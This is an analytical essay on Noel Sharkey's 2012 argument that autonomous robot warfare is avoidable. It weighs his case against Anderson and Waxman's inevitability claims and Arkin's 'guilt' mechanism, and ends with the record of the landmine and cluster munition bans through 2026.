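# Noel Sharkey's "evitability" argument: can states refuse autonomous weapons?

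## What did Sharkey argue, and what did he mean by "evitable"?

Noel Sharkey is a computer scientist who was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. From 2006 he wrote and lectured on the ethics of military robots, and in 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which seeks a treaty against robot weapons. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) called for a worldwide ban on robots that pick out and attack people by themselves.

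An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly that wording in November 2012 and kept it in its revised policy of 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The armed drones of 2012 did not meet the definition, because a person still fired them. Sharkey's book chapter *Killing Made Easy* (2012) described the crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, who sat at consoles thousands of miles from the fighting and decided when a Predator or a Reaper should launch its missiles, sometimes with only a very short time to veto a strike. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches a machine carry out its own decisions and can step in.

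Sharkey believed that the armed forces meant to remove that person, and he quoted their planning documents to show it. In its plan for unmanned aircraft from 2009 to 2047, the US Air Force expected humans to move from "in" to "on" the loop, with swarms of aircraft flying under a single pilot. One practical reason was that an operator cannot steer several aircraft at once, and remote control needs a lot of support staff. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, cited the same plan but reported "no known plans" to take the human out of the firing decision on the drones then in service. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. The Air Force had written a long-range vision, under which machines could be given authority to kill only after political and military leaders had settled the legal and ethical questions. Sharkey described the change as "well underway",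 which is fair for the automation of flight but rather strong for the decision to fire.

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman also give a clear example of the view that Sharkey's title contradicts. They wrote that autonomous weapons "will inevitably enter the future battlefield", one small step at a time. This inevitability claim is that states will build and use such weapons whatever treaties anyone proposes.

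"Evitable" is an old and rare word for avoidable. Sharkey took it from "The Evitable Conflict", a 1950 short story by Isaac Asimov in which vast computers, the Machines, run the world economy. At the end, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines have quietly taken charge of humanity's future, so that people can now avoid every conflict but cannot avoid the Machines. Sharkey's note on the title explains the word but doesn't discuss the plot. The allusion fits his purpose best if Calvin's conclusion is reversed, since he thinks people can avoid handing war to machines but does not suggest they can avoid war itself.

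*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* is a thirteen-page comment piece in the June 2012 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. It went online on 4 March 2013. Sharkey was still writing after the cover date, since he mentions a Pentagon announcement of 5 September 2012 about drone exports. He does not mention the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists reported as dated 21 November 2012, so he was probably writing just before it. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) describe that directive as one of two documents that set off the public debate.

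### Three legal objections

The paper opens with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, including the choice of weapons and targets. The law requires fighters to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, a duty called distinction, and it also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers. Sharkey cites the Harpy, an Israeli munition, as a machine that falls short of these requirements. The Harpy circles over an area and searches for radar signals. When it detects one, it checks a database of friendly radars, and if it finds no match, it dives onto the source. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft post from one on the roof of a school.

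The Harpy is already an autonomous weapon by the definition above, yet Sharkey writes on the same page that every armed robot then in use had a person in the loop. The two statements are compatible only if he has something narrower in mind. His wording elsewhere suggests that he does, since he wants to prohibit lethal targeting of humans by "free-ranging robots". The kind of warfare he calls evitable had therefore not yet begun, although its forerunners were in service.

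Sharkey argued that better robots would still be unable to distinguish civilians from combatants, as the Harpy is, because robots lack three things. Their cameras, lasers and heat sensors may detect a human being but reveal little else, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting up their hoods. Programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions describes a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that a soldier would need to understand why a child is carrying an empty rifle, an example from *Killing Made Easy*. Sharkey allowed that machines might manage some discrimination in narrow settings within fifty years, but he suspected that matching humans "may be computationally intractable". He added in a footnote that some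 unforeseen event could change his mind.

This part of the paper is the most tied to when it was written. The point about definitions assumes that somebody must write the rule down, but a program that learns from examples can sort people into categories without a written rule. Somebody still has to label the examples, and lawyers disagree about the hard ones. Protocol I also requires that a person whose status is in doubt be treated as a civilian, a rule Sharkey quotes in *Killing Made Easy* but does not discuss in the later paper. An engineer could try to make a machine follow this rule by programming it to hold fire below some level of certainty. This would help only if the machine estimated its own certainty reliably, which again depends on its sensors and common sense.

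Proportionality is the legal duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected. Sharkey splits it into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is limiting the damage once someone has decided to attack, by choosing the right munition and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example of a strike near a school with 200 children, the software might identify a bomb that would kill fifty of them instead of all. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which requires judging how many civilian lives the target is worth and whether the strike will help the campaign or turn the local population against it. The law provides no unit for measuring civilian harm or military advantage. Sharkey calls the decision qualitative and subjective, and wants an experienced commander to make it.

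Commanders have no formula for proportionality either, as Sharkey had already acknowledged. In *Killing Made Easy* he writes of the "impossibility of proportionality calculations" and notes that commanders make such decisions almost every day. If human judgement is subjective too, its advantage lies partly in a broader understanding of the situation and partly in the fact that a court can try the commander afterwards, rather than in correct calculation.

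Sharkey's third objection concerns accountability. A robot is not an agent and nobody can punish it. If it kills the wrong people, blame might fall on the commander who sent it, the programmer of the mission, the manufacturer or the officials who approved its deployment, and any of them could claim that someone had tampered with the machine. Anderson and Waxman had argued that trials after the fact are only one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey replies in three sentences that using a weapon without a clear chain of responsibility is immoral, and that more civilians could die if nobody enforces the rules. Unlike the other two objections, this one would not be resolved by better sensors. Legislators might resolve it by making one named person answerable for whatever the robot does, but Sharkey does not consider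 that.

### "Ethical" robots and the guilt variable

Sharkey then spends about a third of the paper on language. He calls mistaken beliefs about robots the "major stumbling block" to a prohibition, because politicians and generals will see no reason to ban robots if they think engineers will soon produce ones that fight more humanely than soldiers. He blames these beliefs on science fiction and journalists, and more seriously on the vocabulary of researchers. A former Pentagon commander had praised robots to the *New York Times* because they do not get hungry or afraid and do not forget their orders, and Sharkey remarks that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine.

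Sharkey draws on a warning that Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, gave his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND, for example, soon believes that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed.

The worked case is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research for the US Army aimed at robots that would obey the laws of war more reliably than people do. One component of his design is a variable for guilt. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain how it works. The program keeps a running score, V_guilt, which can only rise during a mission. After each shot the robot compares the harm it had predicted with the harm that it or nearby troops can observe, and if the actual harm exceeds the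 prediction by more than a set margin, the score goes up. Criticism from human operators also raises it. What the score does is contained in a single rule:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

Max_guilt is a constant the designer or commander chooses. P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions the program allows, and ∅ is the empty set. So once the score passes the limit, the robot may not fire at anything until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the block and takes responsibility. The robot can still fly reconnaissance. Below the limit, the program switches off weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive.

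Each time, it adds a × (β − θ), where β is a weighted total of the harm done, θ is a threshold fixed for the robot before it sets out, and a is a number between 0 and 1. In one simulated patrol, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm, but two civilians die and the blast badly damages a building. Arkin and colleagues weight each civilian death at 1, deaths beyond what the target justified at 50, and excess damage to buildings at 25, which makes 2 + 50 + 25 = 77. With a = 0.75, the result is 57.75 out of a maximum of 100, before any adjustment for the threshold or operator input. They state that the numbers are arbitrary and are meant only to show that the mechanism runs.

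Sharkey compares Arkin's robot to a thermostat. He imagines a care home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the residents fall ill and the law compels him to install a thermostat locked at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision and the device carries it out. In the same way, Arkin's robot stops shooting when a number called "guilt" gets too high, and a more honest name for that number would be "weapons disabler". Sharkey calls words like "guilt" linguistic Trojan horses because they bring in human associations, such as knowing one's duties and being able to answer for one's acts, that nothing in the code supports.

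Sharkey's thermostat comparison is unfair to Arkin on one detail. Sharkey says that the machine relies on human input to register a violation, but in Arkin's design the robot assesses part of the damage itself. The comparison still holds, since a thermostat also takes its own readings, though a fuse might be closer because the robot's weapons stay off once they cut out. Arkin and colleagues also deny, in a footnote, that the robot feels anything a human would recognise as guilt. Sharkey is therefore attacking what readers will take from the word. He has grounds to worry about that, because Arkin and colleagues write in their main text that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion". Sharkey misses what may be the best evidence for his case, which is that the factor a is lower for important missions, so the same two dead civilians produce less "guilt" when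 the target matters more. That might be a defensible setting for a safety device, but it is a peculiar account of guilt.

Most of this does not settle whether the device would save lives. A cut-out could work well despite a bad name, and Sharkey had said in *Killing Made Easy* that Arkin's work would have real value as a set of safety constraints. His more damaging point is that the system depends on sensors nobody had built. It processes reports such as "target identified" and cannot itself tell, in his words, "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin and colleagues concede that they assume accurate target discrimination and that this is beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines to surpass people eventually. The two sides therefore agreed on what robots could do in 2012, but not on what to infer from that forecast.

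Sharkey could also cite the Pentagon's scientific advisers, who warned in July 2012 that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts from writing proper rules for their use. Arkin started his project because of soldiers who behave badly. Sharkey would rather spend the money on giving soldiers better ethical training and monitoring them more closely.

### Gaps in the law and a model to copy

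In the last part of the paper, Sharkey considers whether existing law already deals with the problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state conducts this Article 36 review internally and in good faith and need not publish the result, according to a casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The United States never ratified the Protocol but has conducted formal weapons reviews since 1947.

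Sharkey asks why no state had yet decided whether autonomous robots pass weapons review. He guesses the reason is that a robot does not count as a weapon until someone arms it. A machine that can roam and locate people may therefore escape review throughout its development, and the expensive part of the work is done by the time it carries a gun. The Predator followed roughly this path, entering service for surveillance and receiving missiles in 2001. According to *Killing Made Easy*, US military lawyers held that the combination of aircraft and Hellfire missile did not need its own review because each had already passed one.

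He sees the same obstacle in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states have restricted particular weapons and banned blinding lasers. He fears that states could add armed autonomous robots to the list only after somebody had developed them, "which may then be too late". He also looks at the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among thirty-four countries. It limits exports of unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but not their use.

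In one short paragraph, Sharkey instead recommends following the example of two treaties won by coalitions of non-governmental organisations: the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which he says 133 nations signed, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 adopted. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Sharkey nevertheless reports "little substantial use" of these weapons since, and hopes that the treaties will in time become customary law, which can bind states that never signed. He does not explain why the two campaigns succeeded or whether robots resemble mines in the relevant ways.

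### The argument behind the title

Sharkey's paper contains little argument that autonomous weapons are avoidable. The word "evitability" occurs in the title, the note explaining the title and the abstract, but the body never argues for it by name. Sharkey writes of a stumbling block to the weapons' "evitability" in the abstract and to "a prohibition" in the matching sentence of the body, as if the words were interchangeable. Only a few sentences deal with past bans, the obvious evidence on whether states can refuse a weapon.

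An argument is implied all the same. The following is a reconstruction, and Sharkey does not set it out in these steps:

1. Autonomous weapons cannot meet the duties of distinction and proportionality as well as human soldiers can, and nobody can properly answer for their errors.
2. States ought to ban weapons of which this is true.
3. Whether such weapons come into use depends on decisions by governments, funders and engineers. The technology does not settle it.
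4. The main obstacle to a ban is the false belief that engineers can make robots ethical. Existing law, which does not catch a robot until someone arms it, is another.
5. People can correct the belief, and a new treaty can fill the gap, as the mine and cluster munition campaigns showed even without the great powers.
6. So states can avoid autonomous robot warfare, and they should.

Sharkey writes mostly about premises 1 and 4. He more or less takes premise 2 for granted and never states premise 3, although it is the one that a believer in inevitability would dispute. Premise 5 rests on the short paragraph about mines and cluster munitions. The weakest point seems to be the word "main" in premise 4. Sharkey shows that loose talk about ethical robots exists and could mislead people, but not that governments want autonomous weapons because of it. A general who has never heard of Arkin may want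 them because they are fast and cheap and keep soldiers out of danger, and criticizing wishful mnemonics would not change those reasons.

The conclusion can also mean two things. The claim that states can avoid autonomous warfare requires only that some course of action open to them would avoid it. The claim that they probably will is a forecast, and needs evidence that they have sufficient reason to take that course and stay on it. Sharkey explains his title as "capable of being avoided", which commits him only to the weaker claim. That claim contradicts anyone who says the weapons must come, but not a more careful opponent who says they very likely will. Sharkey had earlier sounded like that opponent himself. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) asked states to "severely restrict or ban" deployment until they had held talks, and urged them to discuss limits before "the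 inevitable proliferation". *Killing Made Easy* repeats the phrase about proliferation. By the time of the *Review* article, he wanted a total ban that also covered development, and he no longer used the word "inevitable".

Near the end of the paper, Sharkey asks what would stop states in danger of losing a war from copying a rival that had gained a strong advantage from autonomous weapons. He offers no answer, and then draws a comparison that makes his own position harder to defend. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, when defending its own survival. Sharkey finds it easy to imagine "autonomous armed robots" in place of "nuclear weapons" in that opinion. Because robots seem the lesser evil, he expects that a state would use them well before it faced collapse.

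Sharkey concludes that an explicit ban is urgent because, without one, military necessity will determine what states do. But a state desperate enough to use an unlawful weapon might break a treaty too. Sharkey made almost the same point in a 2009 endnote, where he said that a state whose survival is in question may use any weapon that exists, whatever the treaties say. If he is right, the only way to prevent its use is to make sure the weapon does not exist when the crisis comes, which may be why the later paper asks for a ban on development. Yet Sharkey had also warned that arming an autonomous robot would be "a relatively simple add-on" once the other technologies were in place. A ban on development would then have to cover machines that are not yet weapons, or accept that a frightened government could quickly arm them, and Sharkey does not say which he would choose.

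## Why do others call autonomous weapons inevitable, and how have they answered the call for a ban?

In their April 2012 draft of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thanked Sharkey for his comments. A few months later he criticised the draft in his own paper, but he did not answer their claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. Anderson and Waxman had written that "some leading roboticists" were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Sharkey pointed out that they cited only Arkin, who in Sharkey's view was researching neither. He also took their title as a sign that the myth of the robot soldier had reached lawyers, although they had called the pairing of "robot" and "soldier" deliberately provocative.

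Anderson and Waxman argue that both supply and demand push militaries towards autonomous weapons. On the supply side, sensors and computers keep improving, so engineers can hand more tasks to machines. On the demand side, US warships already carry defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically, with people watching, because nobody can react fast enough to several missiles at once. A fighter aircraft without a pilot could make turns that no human body would endure, and if it moves too quickly for anyone to steer, its weapons may have to fire at that speed too. An enemy can also jam or hack the radio link to a remote operator, and politicians want to keep their own soldiers, and civilians, out of danger. The argument's main strength is that it works even if no general wants autonomous weapons for their own sake.

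### The scout robot

Their best example starts with peacekeepers in a city who face snipers and ambushes. A commander sends small armed robots ahead of them as scouts. The design then changes in steps, one of which (the third below) appeared only in the longer version of the argument, Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013):

1. The robot looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot.
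2. The robot begins the attack itself, and the operator can only veto it.
3. The robot fires by itself but asks for permission if it expects civilian harm above a set level.
4. The enemy jams or hacks the link, so engineers cut it and leave the robot to its own programming.

Each change is small and solves a real problem. Anderson and Waxman conclude that the human role will fade with no clear point at which someone could call a halt.

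A treaty could still draw a clear line between approval and veto. In the original design, the robot shoots only if the operator approves, but once the operator has only a veto, it shoots unless the operator stops it. Anderson and Waxman would reply that the line may mean little in practice, since an operator who has two seconds to approve each shot may approve them all. They warn in the 2013 paper that a weapon with a nominal supervisor can be "effectively autonomous".

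Engineers could also respond to jamming by programming the robot to hold its fire or come back when it loses contact, instead of cutting the link. That would leave the peacekeepers without protection whenever the enemy chose, and an army whose robots kept shooting would have an advantage over one whose robots didn't. The example is therefore a good explanation of the pressure on governments and of how they might drift into using autonomous weapons without ever deciding to, but it doesn't show that they must give in.

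### What exactly is inevitable?

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called the "steady march of automation" inevitable because it is a feature of technology in general, from self-driving cars to high-frequency trading. Yet in the same paper they predicted that genuine autonomy in weapons would probably remain rare for the foreseeable future, limited to special needs such as very fast reactions. They also counted some existing missile defences as autonomous weapons, such as the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.

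Self-driving cars are decent evidence that automation will spread, and missile defences prove that armed forces will let some weapons choose their own targets. But neither is much evidence that states will send robots to hunt people in a town, the kind of warfare Sharkey calls evitable. Anderson and Waxman offer a weaker argument on that point. They expect that somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, will "likely" build and sell a robot that shoots at whoever is firing a weapon and takes no account of the civilians nearby. The United States would consider such a robot illegal but would still have to defend itself against it. This is plausible, but they claim only that it is likely, not that it is inevitable.

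Anderson and Waxman also write that their prediction is not "a veiled threat" and does not put the technology beyond human control. They call sensible regulation "both possible and desirable". They want each government, beginning with the United States, to review its weapons early and strictly, then compare standards with its allies until shared expectations emerge. By 2017 they allowed that this process might eventually require a treaty, most likely a new protocol to the CCW. So they think no one can stop automation, but they accept that states can limit how they use it. This is compatible with Sharkey's weaker claim that people are able to avoid autonomous robot warfare, though the two sides disagree about whether a ban is a good way to do it.

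Both sides favor acting early. Anderson and Waxman reject the advice to wait and see because designs become hard to change, and a government that has spent heavily on a weapon will not abandon it on legal grounds. Sharkey wanted legal advice to come early for the same reason. But if early choices determine which weapons a country ends up with, those weapons were not inevitable before it made the choices.

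### The case against a ban

The 2013 paper was partly a response to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman first object that a ban would be popular with governments that have no plans to build such weapons but would have "little traction" with the rest. They say some American allies would prefer the United States to move faster, since these allies expect its adversaries to have fewer scruples. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, published in The New Republic, they add that a ban on research would leave law-abiding countries without autonomous defences against those who ignored it.

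This is a reasonable forecast about the great powers, but it also counts against Anderson and Waxman's own proposal. A government that refuses to sign a ban has no obvious reason to follow American best practice. They could reply that the United States loses less when a rival ignores a shared standard than when a rival ignores a ban that the United States has obeyed. That is a good reason for American caution, but it doesn't restrain the rival. Anderson and Waxman do expect shared norms to raise the "political and diplomatic costs" for adversaries who break them. Supporters of the landmine treaty hope for much the same effect on countries that never signed.

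They also object that if the human role shrinks in small steps, states will never agree on which weapons count as autonomous. Their 2012 essay contrasts this with chemical and biological weapons, where everyone knows what the finished weapon is and treaties mainly have to control ingredients that also have lawful uses. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014), co-written by a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, raises the harder case of whether a ban on "lethal decision making" by machines would cover an attack on a tank with a crew inside. Sharkey's own wording, which prohibits the lethal targeting of humans, does not settle this either.

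Still, Anderson and Waxman go too far when they call agreement on a definition "unattainable". States often set limits on continuous quantities, as they did with payload and range for drone exports. Anderson and Waxman also need a definition themselves, because they want "special scrutiny" for any weapon that chooses and attacks targets autonomously. An unclear boundary does less harm in a rule about scrutiny than in a ban, but if lawyers can apply the category for one purpose, they can at least try to apply it for the other.

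A treaty could also avoid defining a technology. Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, proposed basing a convention on the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill". Under that rule, a country could automate navigation, search and tracking without limit as long as a person made the decision to kill. According to Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, the same approach appears in the later United Nations talks, where governments are divided over a treaty that would prohibit certain uses.

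In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman criticize the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners and some governments had adopted. They predict that everyone would sign up to it but mean different things by it. The United States would say that its weapons already had enough human control, while campaigners would say that no autonomous weapon ever could. Other advanced militaries would press the standard on their rivals while secretly building whatever they wanted. Anderson and Waxman also object on principle that the laws of war judge an attack by its effects on people, whereas a demand for human control applies even where a machine would kill fewer civilians. They prefer rules that are neutral between humans and machines. Better drafting could make the phrase less ambiguous, but it could not remove this moral disagreement.

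The risk that states will cheat seems more serious than the problem of definition. Members of any arms treaty have some temptation to cheat while the others comply, and here cheating would be easy to hide because the technology has so many civilian uses. Anderson and colleagues explained in 2014 that a weapon with a human override and one without it are basically the same machine. A programmer can remove the override, and an outside observer could not tell without knowing a lot about how the crew uses the weapon. So even if a treaty defined human approval perfectly, inspectors could not observe it. They might have to rely on the suspected state to hand over records of who approved each strike. Anderson and Waxman note that code can document value judgements that would otherwise stay in people's heads, though they were thinking of accountability, not treaty inspection.

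Part of their case is that the United States could not have kept these capabilities "in the box" by giving them up, because other countries were developing them too. This is an argument against one country abstaining alone, so it doesn't address Sharkey's call for many countries to abstain together.

Finally, Anderson and Waxman think that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Machines might one day identify targets more accurately than frightened or angry soldiers and use less force, but nobody will find out if states prohibit even the research. They say that supporters of a ban must accept responsibility for that risk. Anderson and colleagues use the 2011 war in Libya as an example of how speed can protect civilians. NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in crowded cities, so NATO asked the United States for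 surveillance drones and then for armed ones. But the armed drones were Predators, which had human operators. The example supports using aircraft that can watch a place for hours, but it is weak evidence for removing the person who decides to fire.

The autonomous weapons that they think countries could lawfully field in the near term are also modest. A country might program one not to fire if it detects any human within a certain distance of the target. Such a weapon never aims at people, so a ban on the lethal targeting of humans need not cover it, although the broader ban that Human Rights Watch wanted might. Sharkey's ban would give up the more speculative benefit of a machine that is better than a soldier at deciding which people to shoot.

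### Arkin's defence, and what machines can recognise

Ronald Arkin hopes that robots could treat civilians better than human soldiers do, whose record he calls dismal. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argues that a ban is premature until research has shown whether they could. He reasons that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can also combine information from many sensors, feels no anger, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin thinks Human Rights Watch is inconsistent because it had treated precision-guided bombs as a moral requirement in cities, but now wanted to prohibit another technology before anyone knew whether it would protect civilians.

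Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. His example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Anderson and Waxman draw nearly the opposite lesson from what is evidently the same disaster. In a footnote to their 2012 essay, they blame the crew's misplaced faith in the ship's computer system, which mistook the airliner for a threat.

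Arkin writes that the use of lethal force by autonomous systems is "inevitable, perhaps unless outlawed by international law". By allowing that law might prevent it, he concedes most of what Sharkey needs to call these weapons evitable. Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce such a law, and thinks a ban might be as successful as one on artillery. But he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, and he would not oppose removing them from the battlefield if international society chose to.

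Much then depends on whether machines can tell civilians from combatants. Arkin thought in 2013 that robots could eventually follow the law better than soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". Sharkey doubted it, partly because he thought sensors reveal little beyond the presence of a human. That reason is weaker now, because by 2026 general-purpose AI models can describe what the people in an ordinary photograph are wearing, carrying and doing. In Sharkey's example of a child with an empty rifle, such a model would probably recognize the child as a child, which is a large part of what he thought machines lacked, but it could not tell that the rifle is empty.

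Recognising a person with a gun is only part of the task. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter, who may look alike but have different intentions. A picture often doesn't show who belongs to an armed group, and the soldier on the spot may not know either. A fair test would show machines and soldiers the same scenes, with smoke, damaged sensors and people trying to deceive them, and would count both the civilians attacked and the fighters missed. High scores on clear photographs are no substitute for such a test. Sharkey's doubt looks weaker than it did in 2012, but without that comparison, his refusal to rely on machines for this task is still reasonable.

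Anderson and Waxman report that Arkin has called the whole question a "testable hypothesis", which creates a difficulty for Sharkey's proposed ban on development. Researchers could test recognition software without connecting it to a weapon, but by Sharkey's own account arming it later would be easy. Allowing the tests would therefore allow most of the work on the weapon. But if he forbids them, Anderson and Waxman are right that nobody will learn what was lost because of the ban.

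These writers hardly discuss the 2012 paper. Anderson and colleagues cite it in a 2014 footnote as arguing that autonomous weapons "will never in fact be able to perform adequately". Sharkey's claim was more cautious, and they don't consider in the footnote or the surrounding passage whether the weapons are avoidable. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), James Beldon, a Royal Air Force officer, replied to an article Sharkey had published in 2010, saying that Sharkey's doubts reflected technology "as it is now, not as it might be in the future". In an introduction written in April 2022, Beldon admitted that AI had not advanced as quickly as he had expected, though he might not say so today.

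### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

Technological determinism here means the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working on it. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* argues against applying this belief to AI in general, and notes that the car's dominance only seems inevitable in hindsight. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had made the same complaint about weapons in May 2014 on the blog Duck of Minerva, criticizing Anderson and Waxman, among others. She argued that countries won't necessarily build a weapon just because they can, and that what they do about killer robots is a matter of "political will and imagination". She cited earlier bans as evidence, but several of her readers disputed it.

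More recently, Bareis and Bächle (2025) argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that people know little about how these weapons work and fill the gaps with imagined futures, which then influence policymakers and the public. Beldon's essay, for example, called the move towards autonomy "inevitable, in my view", described any legal ban as at most a "speed bump", and warned that Britain would invite disaster if it did not treat autonomy as part of its future forces. If an officer persuades his government of this, the prediction becomes slightly more likely to come true.

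How much predictions of an arms race matter depends on why states want the weapons. If two rivals would each prefer that neither had them, but each fears being the only one without, each will build if it expects the other to. A confident prediction of an arms race can then start one, and a treaty could help simply by changing what they expect. If each side wants the weapons whatever the other does, predictions make little difference, and a treaty would need strong enforcement. Anderson and Waxman describe both kinds of motive. A state may automate to protect its own soldiers even if nobody else does, or to counter a rival's robots, which is a reason only if the rival has some. In their 2012 essay, they expect the race to be mostly about counters and defences, so on their account a large part of the demand depends on what states believe about each other.

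A country already at war has less to gain from such reassurance. Mykhailo Fedorov, as Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told the *Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy." *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes him and describes large-scale deployment as increasingly likely, but it also cites a September 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who places military AI "at a crossroads" and cautions against treating autonomous warfare as inevitable. Fedorov was stating an aim, which a government can change, but Ukraine would find that hard while Russia is attacking it. Sharkey raised a similar case in 2012 and did not answer it.

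## Do earlier weapons bans show that states can refuse a useful weapon?

Sharkey cites the bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. In each case, many governments gave up a weapon that some armies wanted. But the mine and cluster munition treaties, which he wanted to copy, have weakened since he wrote, and the laser ban is narrower than it sounds.

### How states banned mines and cluster munitions

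An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. It is cheap and can guard ground that an army has no soldiers to watch, so mines were already in use worldwide when the campaign against them began. Governments first tried to deal with them through the CCW, which decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. When a review conference in May 1996 failed to agree on a ban, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one separately, under pressure from a coalition of non-governmental organisations. They had a treaty ready to sign by December 1997. It prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks and clear mined land.

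Anderson and Waxman think campaigners against autonomous weapons learned from the landmine ban that a weapon is inherently wrong if no human aims it at the moment of firing. They reject that moral lesson, but the comparison between mines and autonomous weapons still supports Sharkey's argument. Once armed, a mine attacks without further human action, though it "selects" a target only in the sense that someone steps on it. Most governments have therefore already renounced one crude device that kills people without anyone deciding to kill them.

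A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. It is useful against spread-out troops and vehicles, and armies had used it for decades. Many of the bomblets fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. Norway led the talks on a ban, again outside the CCW, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Several governments wanted exemptions for particular models. Campaigners challenged them to prove that a given model was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10% of bomblets failed to explode on impact, and that 25% of those with a self-destruct mechanism did not work as intended.

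Sharkey could use the same argument. Anyone who wanted to field an autonomous weapon would have to show that it can tell civilians from combatants, so he would not have to show that machines never will. But the Dublin text exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target object, and has electronics to destroy or deactivate itself. This is awkward for Sharkey because the text is one of his two models for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it exempts these munitions partly because they can find their own targets.

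### The record since 2012

Sharkey's figures are right but easy to misread. The 133 countries are those that signed the mine treaty before it came into force in 1999. Others joined later, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 166 members. His figure of 107 countries for the cluster munitions treaty matches the number of signatures that Common Dreams (2010) reported in August 2010, when only 37 countries had ratified it.

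His claim of "little substantial use" was already a bit generous. American campaigners had asked their government to confirm or deny reports that a cluster munition attack in December 2009 killed 41 civilians. By 2026 the claim was false. The Landmine Monitor published on 24 November 2026, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

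The clearance charity MAG reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a tenth more than the year before. The list of governments still laying mines is a better measure of the ban than this total, which includes victims of weapons left over from old wars. In Syria, for example, casualties rose by more than half, largely because civilians came home after the Assad government fell.

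The cluster munition figures are easier to interpret. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), cluster munitions killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 through remnants. At least 927 of those casualties were in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Israel and the United States also faced allegations of use, but a researcher quoted in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) said the monitoring team could not verify them.

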